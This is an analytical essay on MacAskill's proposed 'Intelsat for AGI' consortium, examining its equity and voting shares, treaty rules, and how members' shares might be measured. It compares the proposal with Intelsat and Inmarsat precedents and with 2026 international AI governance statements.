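In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), MacAskill proposed an organisation he called "Intelsat for AGI". He published the paper as unfinished work from a line of research he did not plan to continue, and he expected many of the details to be wrong.

The nine founders would be the Five Eyes countries and four countries important to the supply of chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). MacAskill left Taiwan out because he thought its absence would make China more likely to join later. China, Taiwan, other countries, and companies worth more than a trillion dollars could become non-founding members.

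| Holder | Share of equity (%) |
|---|---:|
| United States | 52 |
| The eight other founders, together | 15 |
| All countries "in good standing" | 10 |
| Later members, including companies | 23 |

The founders would invest in proportion to their shares, and the project would sell the last 23 per cent in stages to pay for successive training runs. MacAskill expected the largest training run to cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade. Countries in good standing would apparently get their 10 per cent free, so the investors would cover the cost of that share. The United States would then pay 52/90 of a trillion-dollar run, or about 578 billion dollars, for 52 per cent of the profits.

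Under the draft treaty, a member could train a model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP (arithmetic operations used in training) only if the project approved and the member let inspectors verify that the model was not gaining the ability to automate much of AI research. The project could change the threshold as methods improved. These terms are closer to a licence than to the ban on all frontier training outside the project that MacAskill's summary describes.

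A non-member country would be in good standing if it verifiably kept to the same limit and did not attack members, including by cyberattack. These countries would share half of the 10 per cent of profit equally and the other half in proportion to population. If 190 countries qualified and annual profit were 100 billion dollars, each would get about 26 million dollars from the equal half. India, with about 18 per cent of the world's people, would get roughly 900 million more from the other half. Countries in good standing could also buy access to some of the models, and members would promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would cut off all AI-related trade with countries not in good standing.

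One or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, would develop the models under contract, with training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be. Half the computing capacity would be in the United States and half in the other founding countries. Leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would also encrypt its models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and split them among the founders.

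### What the votes would add up to

The United States could pass any ordinary decision alone. In MacAskill's summary, a major decision needs two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, which means six of the nine. The draft treaty gives a list of major decisions:

- which company develops AGI, and whether to pass intellectual property to a company
- limits on the principles a model must follow, for example to stop it from being loyal to one country or person
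- when to deploy a model or release its weights
- excluding a would-be member, and deciding whether a non-member is in good standing
- enforcing the agreement and amending the treaty

Budgets and prices are not on this list. Comsat needed allies to decide both in 1964, so the United States would have more freedom over money this time. The draft does not define deployment. If it means only release to customers, the United States could decide alone to use a new model for AI research inside the project. A separate safety policy, which needs a two-thirds vote, might prevent this, but its content is undecided.

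The nine founders together have 67 per cent, a third of a percentage point more than two-thirds. Everybody else combined could therefore not block a major decision that all the founders supported, even if China bought the whole 23 per cent. The Five Eyes alone would be one founder short of the necessary six, and the four chip countries could block any major decision if they voted together. One reader who commented on the plan mistook the 67 per cent for the Five Eyes' share and objected that five countries would rule the world. The objection is still partly valid for countries outside the nine.

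A more serious problem is that companies can own shares but cannot vote. The United States has 52 per cent of the votes only if every other share also carries a vote. The table shows its percentage of the votes if the two-thirds rule counts only voting shares.

| Shares that carry votes | Total | American share of votes (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| All shares, with countries holding the whole 23 per cent | 100 | 52.0 |
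| Companies buy half of the 23 per cent | 88.5 | 58.8 |
| Companies buy all of it, or nobody has bought it yet | 77 | 67.5 |
| Founders only | 67 | 77.6 |

In the last two cases the United States would have two-thirds of the votes without any ally. This could happen on the first day, before the project had sold any of the 23 per cent. The other founders would then have to rely on the rule that six of the nine must agree, which appears in MacAskill's summary but not in the draft treaty. If the threshold is instead two-thirds of all equity, the United States would need 14.67 points from others, which at first would require the support of practically every other founder. The 1964 agreement avoided this ambiguity by using fixed margins.

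### What it takes from 1964 and drops from 1973

Most of the design comes from Intelsat's interim agreements.

| | Intelsat, 1964 | Intelsat, 1973 | Proposal, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of shares | Traffic forecasts, then fixed | Use, reset every year | Fixed by treaty |
| American votes | 61%, at least 50.63% after newcomers | At most 40% | 52% |
| Can the US pass ordinary decisions alone? | Yes, if enough others attend | No | Yes |
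| Can companies vote? | Yes, as Signatories | Yes, as Signatories | No |
| Body with equal votes | None | Two | None |
| Way for small members to share a seat | Yes | Yes | None given |

The change with the largest effect is that shares would no longer follow use. The American share would no longer fall automatically, and disputes over prices could return. Suppose the United States accounts for 30 per cent of paid use of the consortium's models but owns 52 per cent of the equity. If the project raises its charges by 100 dollars in total, American users pay 30 dollars more and the United States receives 52 dollars as an owner. It could also impose the increase alone, since prices need only a simple majority.

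MacAskill fixes the American share at 52 per cent because he thinks the United States would not accept less. The likely alternative, in his view, is American dominance without any consortium. He may be right, but a fixed share means that other countries' influence can grow only through a new treaty.

Like the 1964 agreements, Forethought's draft is interim, and definitive arrangements must follow within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. The draft does not cover what happens if the talks overrun, as Intelsat's did. If amending the treaty is the only way to get new terms, the United States could block them with its 52 per cent share. The allies would also be negotiating after AGI existed, when they might have much less to bargain with.

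The board would include only countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment. The draft doesn't divide the 15 per cent among the eight smaller founders. If they split it by the size of their economies, New Zealand would probably have too little for a seat.

### Leaks and the concentration of power

MacAskill acknowledges that including more countries increases the number of people and places the technology could be stolen from. One response is to share less than Intelsat did. The consortium would own the models, and members would get only encrypted pieces of the weights, which they could use if two-thirds of the founders agreed. Secret sharing can enforce this by splitting a decryption key into nine parts, so that any six can rebuild the key but any five reveal nothing about it.

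This protects a model better in storage than in use, because a computer normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and whoever controls the machines may then be able to copy them. MacAskill's proposal includes the idea only if it proves technically feasible. Forethought also replies that strict security rules could bind contractors and governments, and that a country inside the project has less reason to build or publish a rival model.

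The same measures are supposed to stop the United States from seizing the project once it has AGI. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, MacAskill and Rose Hadshar argue that the leading project would gain more power over the rest of the world if AI progress were faster, lasted longer and relied less on outsiders. Such a lead would make ordinary votes hard to enforce. Kill switches would give the founders a physical check, as ground stations did for Intelsat's members. If each founder could use them alone, New Zealand would have more power to stop the project than its votes alone would give it.

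The two aims conflict, because spreading data centres and pieces of the weights across nine countries makes an American takeover harder but gives spies more targets. MacAskill also suspects that the US government would not accept the kill switches. A milder version would let each founder own some of the chips and destroy only those.

Critics also worry that any monopoly on AGI would concentrate power, whoever sat on its board. Supporters reply that private development might do the same, because one company could pull ahead of the rest, and its directors would answer to fewer people than nine governments do. The comparison depends heavily on whether the founders could restrain the largest member, and the draft treaty is weakest on this point.

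### China and the rest of the world

MacAskill admits that the small group of founders is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as possibly the only feasible way to get any real international control. He assumes the United States would refuse to have China as a founder, and proposes inviting China to buy shares instead.

If China joined, it could buy advanced chips, but it would need permission from an American-controlled body to train its best models. It would have no founder's vote and no way to block a decision by the nine. A government with strong AI companies of its own seems unlikely to accept this unless it expected to lose the AI race badly. The Soviet Union had much less to lose when it turned down a milder version of the same offer from Intelsat.

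In its 2025 report, Forethought conceded that including China might reduce racing and the risk of war. One commenter on the 2026 proposal raised the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control, and argued that the AI race, like the nuclear race then, had already started. The proposal's benefits for countries in good standing are meant to address this by making restraint more attractive than racing. They might work well for a country with no frontier models to give up, but the concern was mainly about countries that have them.

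### Would the United States join?

Forethought lists several reasons for the US government to agree to an international project. Allies would share the cost, supply researchers and give the project priority access to chips. Some of the best American researchers might also be more willing to join an international project and accept its security rules than to do the same for a purely national one.

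The allies could also apply pressure. MacAskill wants the smaller democracies to form a coalition before they approach Washington, much as the Europeans did in 1963. They could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines, close their markets or build a competing system, an "Airbus for AGI". He also mentions that some countries might threaten an American project with cyberattacks or war. He accepts that many of these steps look very unlikely today, but thinks governments would behave differently if they believed that AGI was close and that missing out could leave them powerless.

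MacAskill argues that the threats need not be very credible because the terms leave the United States in charge of most decisions. Those terms make American consent more likely but give the allies less reason to join, since they would pay a lot for limited influence. The proposed coalition also lacks one of the best sources of leverage, because TSMC is in Taiwan, which is not a founder.

MacAskill distinguishes two situations. American leaders might see AI as a very important technology comparable to electricity, in which case sharing costs would be a main attraction of the consortium. Or they might expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, and accept much larger sacrifices. He thinks the consortium is more likely in the second situation, but that the first is more likely to occur.

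### Is one project desirable at all?

MacAskill favours an international project only tentatively, mainly because a temporary monopoly would let its developers slow down or pause at dangerous moments without a rival overtaking them. He would accept AGI arriving sooner, through larger training runs, in exchange for that control.

A single project could have serious drawbacks. It might be bureaucratic, innovate less than competing companies and make worse decisions about safety. If it failed to enforce the training limit, it would have sped up AI without gaining the ability to pause. MacAskill has become more hesitant about the proposal since he first wrote it. He now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion would be fairly muted, and that companies will solve alignment (making AI systems behave as intended) for ordinary commercial reasons.

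### Rival designs

Forethought compares the plan with three alternatives. A purely American government project might move faster, but nobody abroad could restrain it. Regulated private companies would spread power more widely and probably innovate more, but they would race each other. A UN-led project would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, but MacAskill thinks that it is less feasible and that the Security Council could paralyse it.

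MacAskill has also proposed a global convention to govern an intelligence explosion, in a companion note in Forethought's *Articles by William MacAskill*. Hadshar discussed the convention alongside the Intelsat model in an interview for Forethought.

In June 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a looser arrangement, an American-led alliance to set rules for AI. They suggested it at a private lunch with President Trump and other leaders during the G7 summit. The lunch produced no binding result, according to *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026). Such an alliance could have a similar membership to MacAskill's, but the companies would keep their models and governments would own nothing jointly.

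### Where governments stood at the end of 2026

Governments have mostly discussed common rules and testing. In September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed a statement, published in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI passed certain capability thresholds. The institution would not develop AI itself.

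The Paris Call of 9 November was more detailed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies. By the next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, including Britain and Japan. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and better sharing of information about serious incidents. Developers also promised ways to shut down models under their control, including during training. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacked means of enforcement.

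MacAskill's training limit would achieve little without verification, but the published versions of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) differ in how they treat it. The Dutch and Élysée versions list verification among the areas where results are urgent, while the Canadian version does not.

Besides the United States, he proposed eight founders, six of which signed at least one of these two statements. New Zealand, South Korea and the United States appear on neither list. In September Trump had executives sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

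At an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The framework could start with agreement on safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries also needed common methods to verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026), but he did not propose that governments build AI together.

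Some participants in Barbados suggested that governments, businesses and philanthropies create regional pools of GPUs, the chips used for AI, so that every country had a basic level of computing power. This is closer to Intelsat's jointly owned satellites than anything in the Paris Call, but it is meant to give poorer countries access to AI rather than to control the most advanced AI.

None of these statements endorses joint development of AGI, and no government appears to have adopted either Forethought proposal. The nearest thing to an exception is the European Future AI Lab. According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, European countries have agreed to set up this joint public-private laboratory for frontier models, partly to rely less on American and Chinese suppliers. It should start work in the second quarter of 2027, with initial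 funding of just over a billion euros, roughly a thousandth of what MacAskill expects a single training run to cost by the end of the decade.

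## What would count as a share in an AI consortium, and who would hold it

MacAskill's proposal would fix the American share by treaty at 52 per cent. The main alternative is to do what Intelsat did from 1973 and recalculate each member's share from its use of the system. This was fairly easy for Intelsat, which owned all the satellites and charged everyone who used them, so its accounts contained the figures it needed. An AI consortium would have to choose what to count, such as the charges that users in each country pay, the computing they consume or the capital each country invests.

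### Charges, computing or capital

Charges are the closest match to Intelsat's method, and would work well if the consortium sold access to its models directly. But AI companies often sell through distributors. Amazon, Google and other distributors brought in about 47 per cent of Anthropic's sales in 2025, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026) reported that Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of each dollar, but Anthropic counted the whole dollar as revenue. OpenAI had told investors that this inflated Anthropic's figures by billions of dollars.

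The same accounting dispute would affect votes in a consortium. Suppose customers in one country spend 100 dollars buying directly from the consortium, and customers in another spend 100 dollars buying through Amazon. If the consortium counts only the money it receives, the first country gets credit for 100 dollars and the second for 84.

Measuring computing would avoid the question of distributors' fees, but counting conversations would not measure it accurately. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) compares conversations by tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Conversations about building apps used more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation used about a fifth as many. Two conversations can therefore differ fifteenfold in the computing they need.

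The consortium would also use a lot of computing itself. OpenAI used roughly half its computing in 2025 for research and training and the other half to serve users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Intelsat treated building satellites as a capital cost and counted only traffic as use. A consortium could likewise treat training as a capital cost and count only the computing that serves users.

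Capital is the easiest of the three to measure, but shares based on it would no longer follow use. At Intelsat, a country's traffic determined how much it had to invest. If votes depended on capital alone, a rich government could buy more of them, as it could in an ordinary company.

### The American share under each measure

In 2025 figures, the United States accounted for 21.6 per cent of the use of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, according to Anthropic's *Economic Research*. India came second, and Anthropic's *India brief* puts its share at 5.8 per cent that November. The United States accounted for a much larger share of Anthropic's revenue, about two-thirds in 2025.

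Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, uses customs records to estimate where AI chips go. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. The American share of new compute reached 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found an American share of about 75 per cent in an earlier dataset of 500 machines, so the general picture seems reliable.

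Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace estimated that the biggest American technology companies would invest about 670 billion dollars in computing clusters in 2026. They put worldwide spending on data centres by companies and governments at almost a trillion dollars.

The table below applies Intelsat's 40 per cent cap and Inmarsat's 25 per cent cap to these figures, as if every country were a member. The last column gives the American contribution to MacAskill's trillion-dollar training run.

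| Measure | American share (%) | Votes with a 40% cap (%) | Votes with a 25% cap (%) | Capital owed ($ billion) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Use of Claude.ai, 2025 | 21.6 | 21.6 | 21.6 | 216 |
| Anthropic's revenue, 2025 | about 67 | 40 | 25 | about 670 |
| Capital spending, 2026 | about 67 | 40 | 25 | about 670 |
| AI compute since 2022 | 72 | 40 | 25 | 720 |
| New AI compute, first half of 2026 | 78 | 40 | 25 | 780 |

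Without a cap, the United States would hold 21.6 per cent of the votes if shares were based on Claude use and 72 per cent if they were based on compute. If a decision required two-thirds of the votes, the United States would need allies with almost 12 points more to block it with the smaller share, but could pass it alone with the larger one. Its share by revenue would be almost exactly two-thirds, but the figure is too rough to tell whether it is above or below.

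The caps remove most of this difference in votes. The choice of measure changes the American vote by 18 points under a 40 per cent cap, but by only 3.4 points under a 25 per cent cap. But the caps don't reduce what the United States pays. If shares were based on compute and the lower cap applied, it would pay 720 billion dollars for 25 per cent of the votes. That is about 29 billion per percentage point, compared with less than 4 billion for the other members. Congress seems unlikely to agree to this.

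Inmarsat's cap might not hold in this case, because a large holder could offer its excess shares to the others and vote with whatever they didn't buy. The United States would offer 47 percentage points, and the others would need 470 billion dollars to buy them all.

The American share would also depend on which countries joined. It would rise above 25 per cent if the countries that stayed out together accounted for more than 13.6 per cent of Claude use, and above 40 per cent if they accounted for more than 46 per cent. In a small consortium of close allies, the United States could therefore reach either cap even with the measure least favourable to it.

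The choice about training could matter as much as any of this. Suppose the consortium gave development and serving users equal weight, as in OpenAI's split, and allocated the half for serving users by each country's share of Claude use. If it credited all the development to the United States because the developers worked there, the American share would be 50 + 10.8 = 60.8 per cent, close to Comsat's 1964 quota of 61 per cent.

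### How good are the figures?

Claude is one company's service, and China has AI services of its own. Subscriptions brought in less than a fifth of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, so figures for Claude.ai leave out most of what customers paid for. Anthropic also reports on software that connects directly to its models, but not on software that connects through another company's cloud. The national ranking also changes quickly. Brazil was third in the earlier figures, but by January 2026 Anthropic listed the top five as the United States, India, Japan, Britain and South Korea.

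The compute figures cover all kinds of AI, and frontier models probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. A country's share also depends on whether chips or computing power are counted. China has about 18 per cent of AI chips but only about 10 per cent of the computing power, because many of its chips are slower.

Smuggling adds more uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. A consortium that relied on its members' customs records would have to decide which country's figures to use.

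### Whose use is it?

A German hospital might pay an American company for a model that runs in a Norwegian data centre. The consortium could credit this use to Germany, the United States or Norway. Counting by company can give a very different result from counting by territory. In their *AI supply chain country report* (2026), Liu and Turobov link Swiss companies to nine positions in the AI supply chain, such as a type of component or service, but find only one of these activities on Swiss territory. They link Vietnamese companies to one position and find four on Vietnamese territory. They add that neither kind of link is enough to establish that a government has control.

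In calculating investment shares, Inmarsat split the use from each call between the ship's flag state and the country at the land end, and credited none to the country whose ground station handled it. A data centre is the nearest thing in AI to a ground station, so under the same rule a country such as Norway would get no share for hosting one.

The half-and-half split is harder to transfer. A telephone call has a person at each end, but the hospital is communicating with a machine owned by all the consortium's members, so the only user is in Germany. The members could split the credit between the user's country and the country with the data centre, but this would be a political compromise, and it would favour the United States. Averaging the American shares of Claude use and compute gives 46.8 per cent, which is above both caps.

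Basing shares on the location of data centres would also exclude most of the world. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), only 32 countries have data centres capable of advanced AI development. The others would get only whatever minimum share the treaty gave them. A small country with cheap electricity could hold a large share despite having few users, much like a flag-of-convenience state in shipping. Inmarsat's founders assumed that flag-of-convenience states would want a smaller share to avoid the cost, but a rich state with many data centres might prefer to keep the votes.

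Crediting the chips' owner would give another answer. If a Chinese company rents American-owned chips in Malaysia, the owner is American, the location is Malaysian and the user is Chinese. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* leaves such rentals out of China's total. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that companies may also build data centres abroad, which its ownership figures don't track.

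The user's country seems the fairest choice, but the consortium might not know who the users are. 龙 reported that two unnamed customers each accounted for 12 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. If a software company in California builds a product on Claude and sells it in India and Brazil, Anthropic bills the company in California. This may partly explain why the American share of revenue differs from the American share of Claude.ai use.

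The consortium could require companies like this to report where their customers are. Inmarsat's Operating Agreement, printed with the *Convention on the International Maritime Satellite Organization*, similarly required Signatories, in normal circumstances, to supply the information needed to measure use. But an AI customer's location would be harder to check than a ship's registered flag, because the customer can hide it and a multinational company can buy through whichever subsidiary suits it.

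### Votes on whether to release or stop a model

Countries with more telephone traffic had more votes on satellites, budgets and charges. This was mostly harmless because heavy users had good reason to want reliable service at a sensible cost, and Intelsat's Board never had to decide whether a new satellite was too dangerous to use.

The board of an AI consortium might have to decide whether to release or delay each new model. If votes were based on use, the countries that relied most on the models would have the most votes, and they would also lose the most from a delay. But the harm from releasing a dangerous model could fall on other countries. Someone could use it to attack banks and power stations in a country that hardly uses AI.

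Giving heavy users more votes has some merit, because they would probably understand the models better and would suffer from accidents themselves. A country that uses the models little could vote for endless delay and lose almost nothing in the short term, and it might underestimate what it would gain from the next model. Use is a reasonable guide to who should decide on prices, though it doesn't reliably show who bears the risk.

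Restrictions would also change members' shares of the vote. Suppose a member accounts for 12 of 100 units of use, and the board wants to restrict a capability that half of the member's use depends on. If nobody else is affected, the member would have 6 of 94 units, or 6.4 per cent. By agreeing to the restriction, it would lose nearly half its votes and have less influence when the board decided whether to lift it.

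Governments could also increase their use to gain votes. A member with 5 of 100 units of use would need about 5.6 more to reach 10 per cent of the new total. At a billion dollars a unit, this would cost $5.6 billion a year. But Intelsat's formula returns income left after running costs to the owners by share. If running costs take half the income, the member gets back $2.8 billion of its extra spending, though it also has to buy a larger share of the capital. Use would be easier to inflate than it was in Intelsat, because a government could leave AI systems running day and night on work of little value, whereas a telephone ministry would have struggled to create so many extra calls.

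Equal votes would remove this incentive, and Intelsat's treaty offers a partial precedent. States had equal votes in Intelsat's Assembly of Parties. Article VII of the 1971 *Agreement* let the Assembly decide on measures to stop Intelsat's activities from conflicting with any general multilateral convention that at least two-thirds of Intelsat's members had joined. Specialised services also needed the Assembly's authorisation, and the treaty barred military ones. An AI consortium could give an equal-vote body the power to enforce a separate treaty on AI safety.

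Such a body would be badly suited to decisions on individual models. Intelsat's Assembly normally met every two years, and members could call an extra meeting only if a third of them supported it. If 150 states voted on a release that required a two-thirds majority, 51 could stop it. If each of those 51 held Intelsat's minimum share of 0.05 per cent, together they would have supplied 2.55 per cent of the money. Investors would be reluctant to put up a trillion dollars on these terms.

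A separate supermajority is more practical, but its effect depends on which decision requires it. A minority can delay a model if releasing it needs two-thirds of the votes, or keep it running if stopping it does. The draft treaty that Forethought published requires two-thirds for deployment but doesn't list withdrawing a model already in use as a major decision. A withdrawal would apparently need only a simple majority, so the United States could order or prevent it alone.

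A better arrangement might combine several rules. States could agree on safety standards in advance, with equal votes, and a small technical body could judge whether each model met them. Members would decide budgets and prices by weighted vote. If something went wrong, a few members could halt a model briefly, but a longer halt would need a supermajority of states. Members could misuse short halts to hurt a competitor, so the treaty would have to limit how often they could call one.

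### AI companies as Signatories

Telephone companies were natural Signatories because they bought satellite capacity wholesale and sold it to the public. Amazon, Google and Microsoft come closest to this role in AI. They resell Anthropic's models, and Anthropic owes them at least 269 billion dollars for computing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). OpenAI and Anthropic have leading models but own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI. If Washington wanted a single Signatory, it would have to choose between the model developers and the hardware owners, or create a new company for them to invest in, as Congress did with Comsat.

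Allowing several American Signatories would weaken the caps. Intelsat's cap on each Signatory was in practice a cap on each country. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. If shares followed ownership and none of the five held more than 40 per cent, they would keep all their votes. Together they could pass any proposal under Intelsat's rule, which required the support of four Governors with two-thirds of the voting weight. Inmarsat's rule would stop them, because it also required a majority of the representatives to agree. A cap on each country's combined votes would be simpler.

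How a company voted would also depend on who controlled it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for its first public sale of shares, describes the company's structure. A trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic generally elects most of the directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders will have 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other shareholder matters, but the share carrying those votes will give it no right to profits. The outside investors who supply the capital would therefore have little control over how Anthropic voted in a consortium.

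This could help in safety decisions, because the trustees wouldn't profit from releasing a model. But the trust is meant to be independent, and the US government would probably need a new law to instruct Anthropic as it once instructed Comsat.

Companies would also bring conflicts of interest. A developer with a vote could help decide whether to release its own model, much as Comsat was both Intelsat's largest owner and its manager. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, supply its computing, sell its models and compete with it. If only states held shares, these conflicts would not reach the board directly, but governments don't own the leading models and would have to buy or hire what they needed from the same companies. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that governments' share of AI supercomputing shrank between 2019 and 2025.

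### From 200 million dollars to a trillion

The next table compares the 200 million dollars that Intelsat's founders expected to spend with the sums now involved in AI. The figure for Anthropic's computing commitments, most of which it cannot cancel, comes from *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026).

| Item | $ billion | Multiple of Intelsat's estimate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Intelsat's space segment, 1964 estimate | 0.2 | 1 |
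| Money Anthropic had raised by June 2026 | 141.1 | about 700 |
| Anthropic's computing commitments, September 2026 | 518 | about 2,600 |
| Spending by the biggest American technology companies, 2026 | 670 | about 3,350 |
| One training run by the end of the decade, MacAskill's estimate | 1,000 | 5,000 |

American consumer prices have risen roughly tenfold since 1964, so a trillion-dollar training run would cost about 500 times as much in real terms as the first satellite system. A share of 0.05 per cent cost Vatican City 100,000 dollars in 1964. The same share of the training run would cost 500 million dollars, which is more, before adjusting for inflation, than the founders' estimate for the whole satellite system. Poor countries could join only if the minimum share were much smaller or if others paid for their shares.

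The sums also change too fast for a treaty. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had about 55 billion dollars of computing commitments that it could not cancel. Nine months later, the total was more than nine times as large. Intelsat's permanent agreements took 27 months to negotiate, so a capital ceiling written into an AI treaty might be far too low before the members had ratified it.

State ownership would therefore require legislatures to approve hundreds of billions of dollars, whereas Comsat's private shareholders supplied the American capital in 1964. The 2026 proposal would let companies invest without voting, which large investors sometimes accept. Anthropic's non-voting shares, for example, are held mainly by its strategic business partners. But Amazon and Google also earn money by selling computing to Anthropic and reselling its models. Companies would probably want similar contracts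 from a consortium, and even if governments held all the formal votes, they could find it hard to overrule the firms that ran the consortium's computers.
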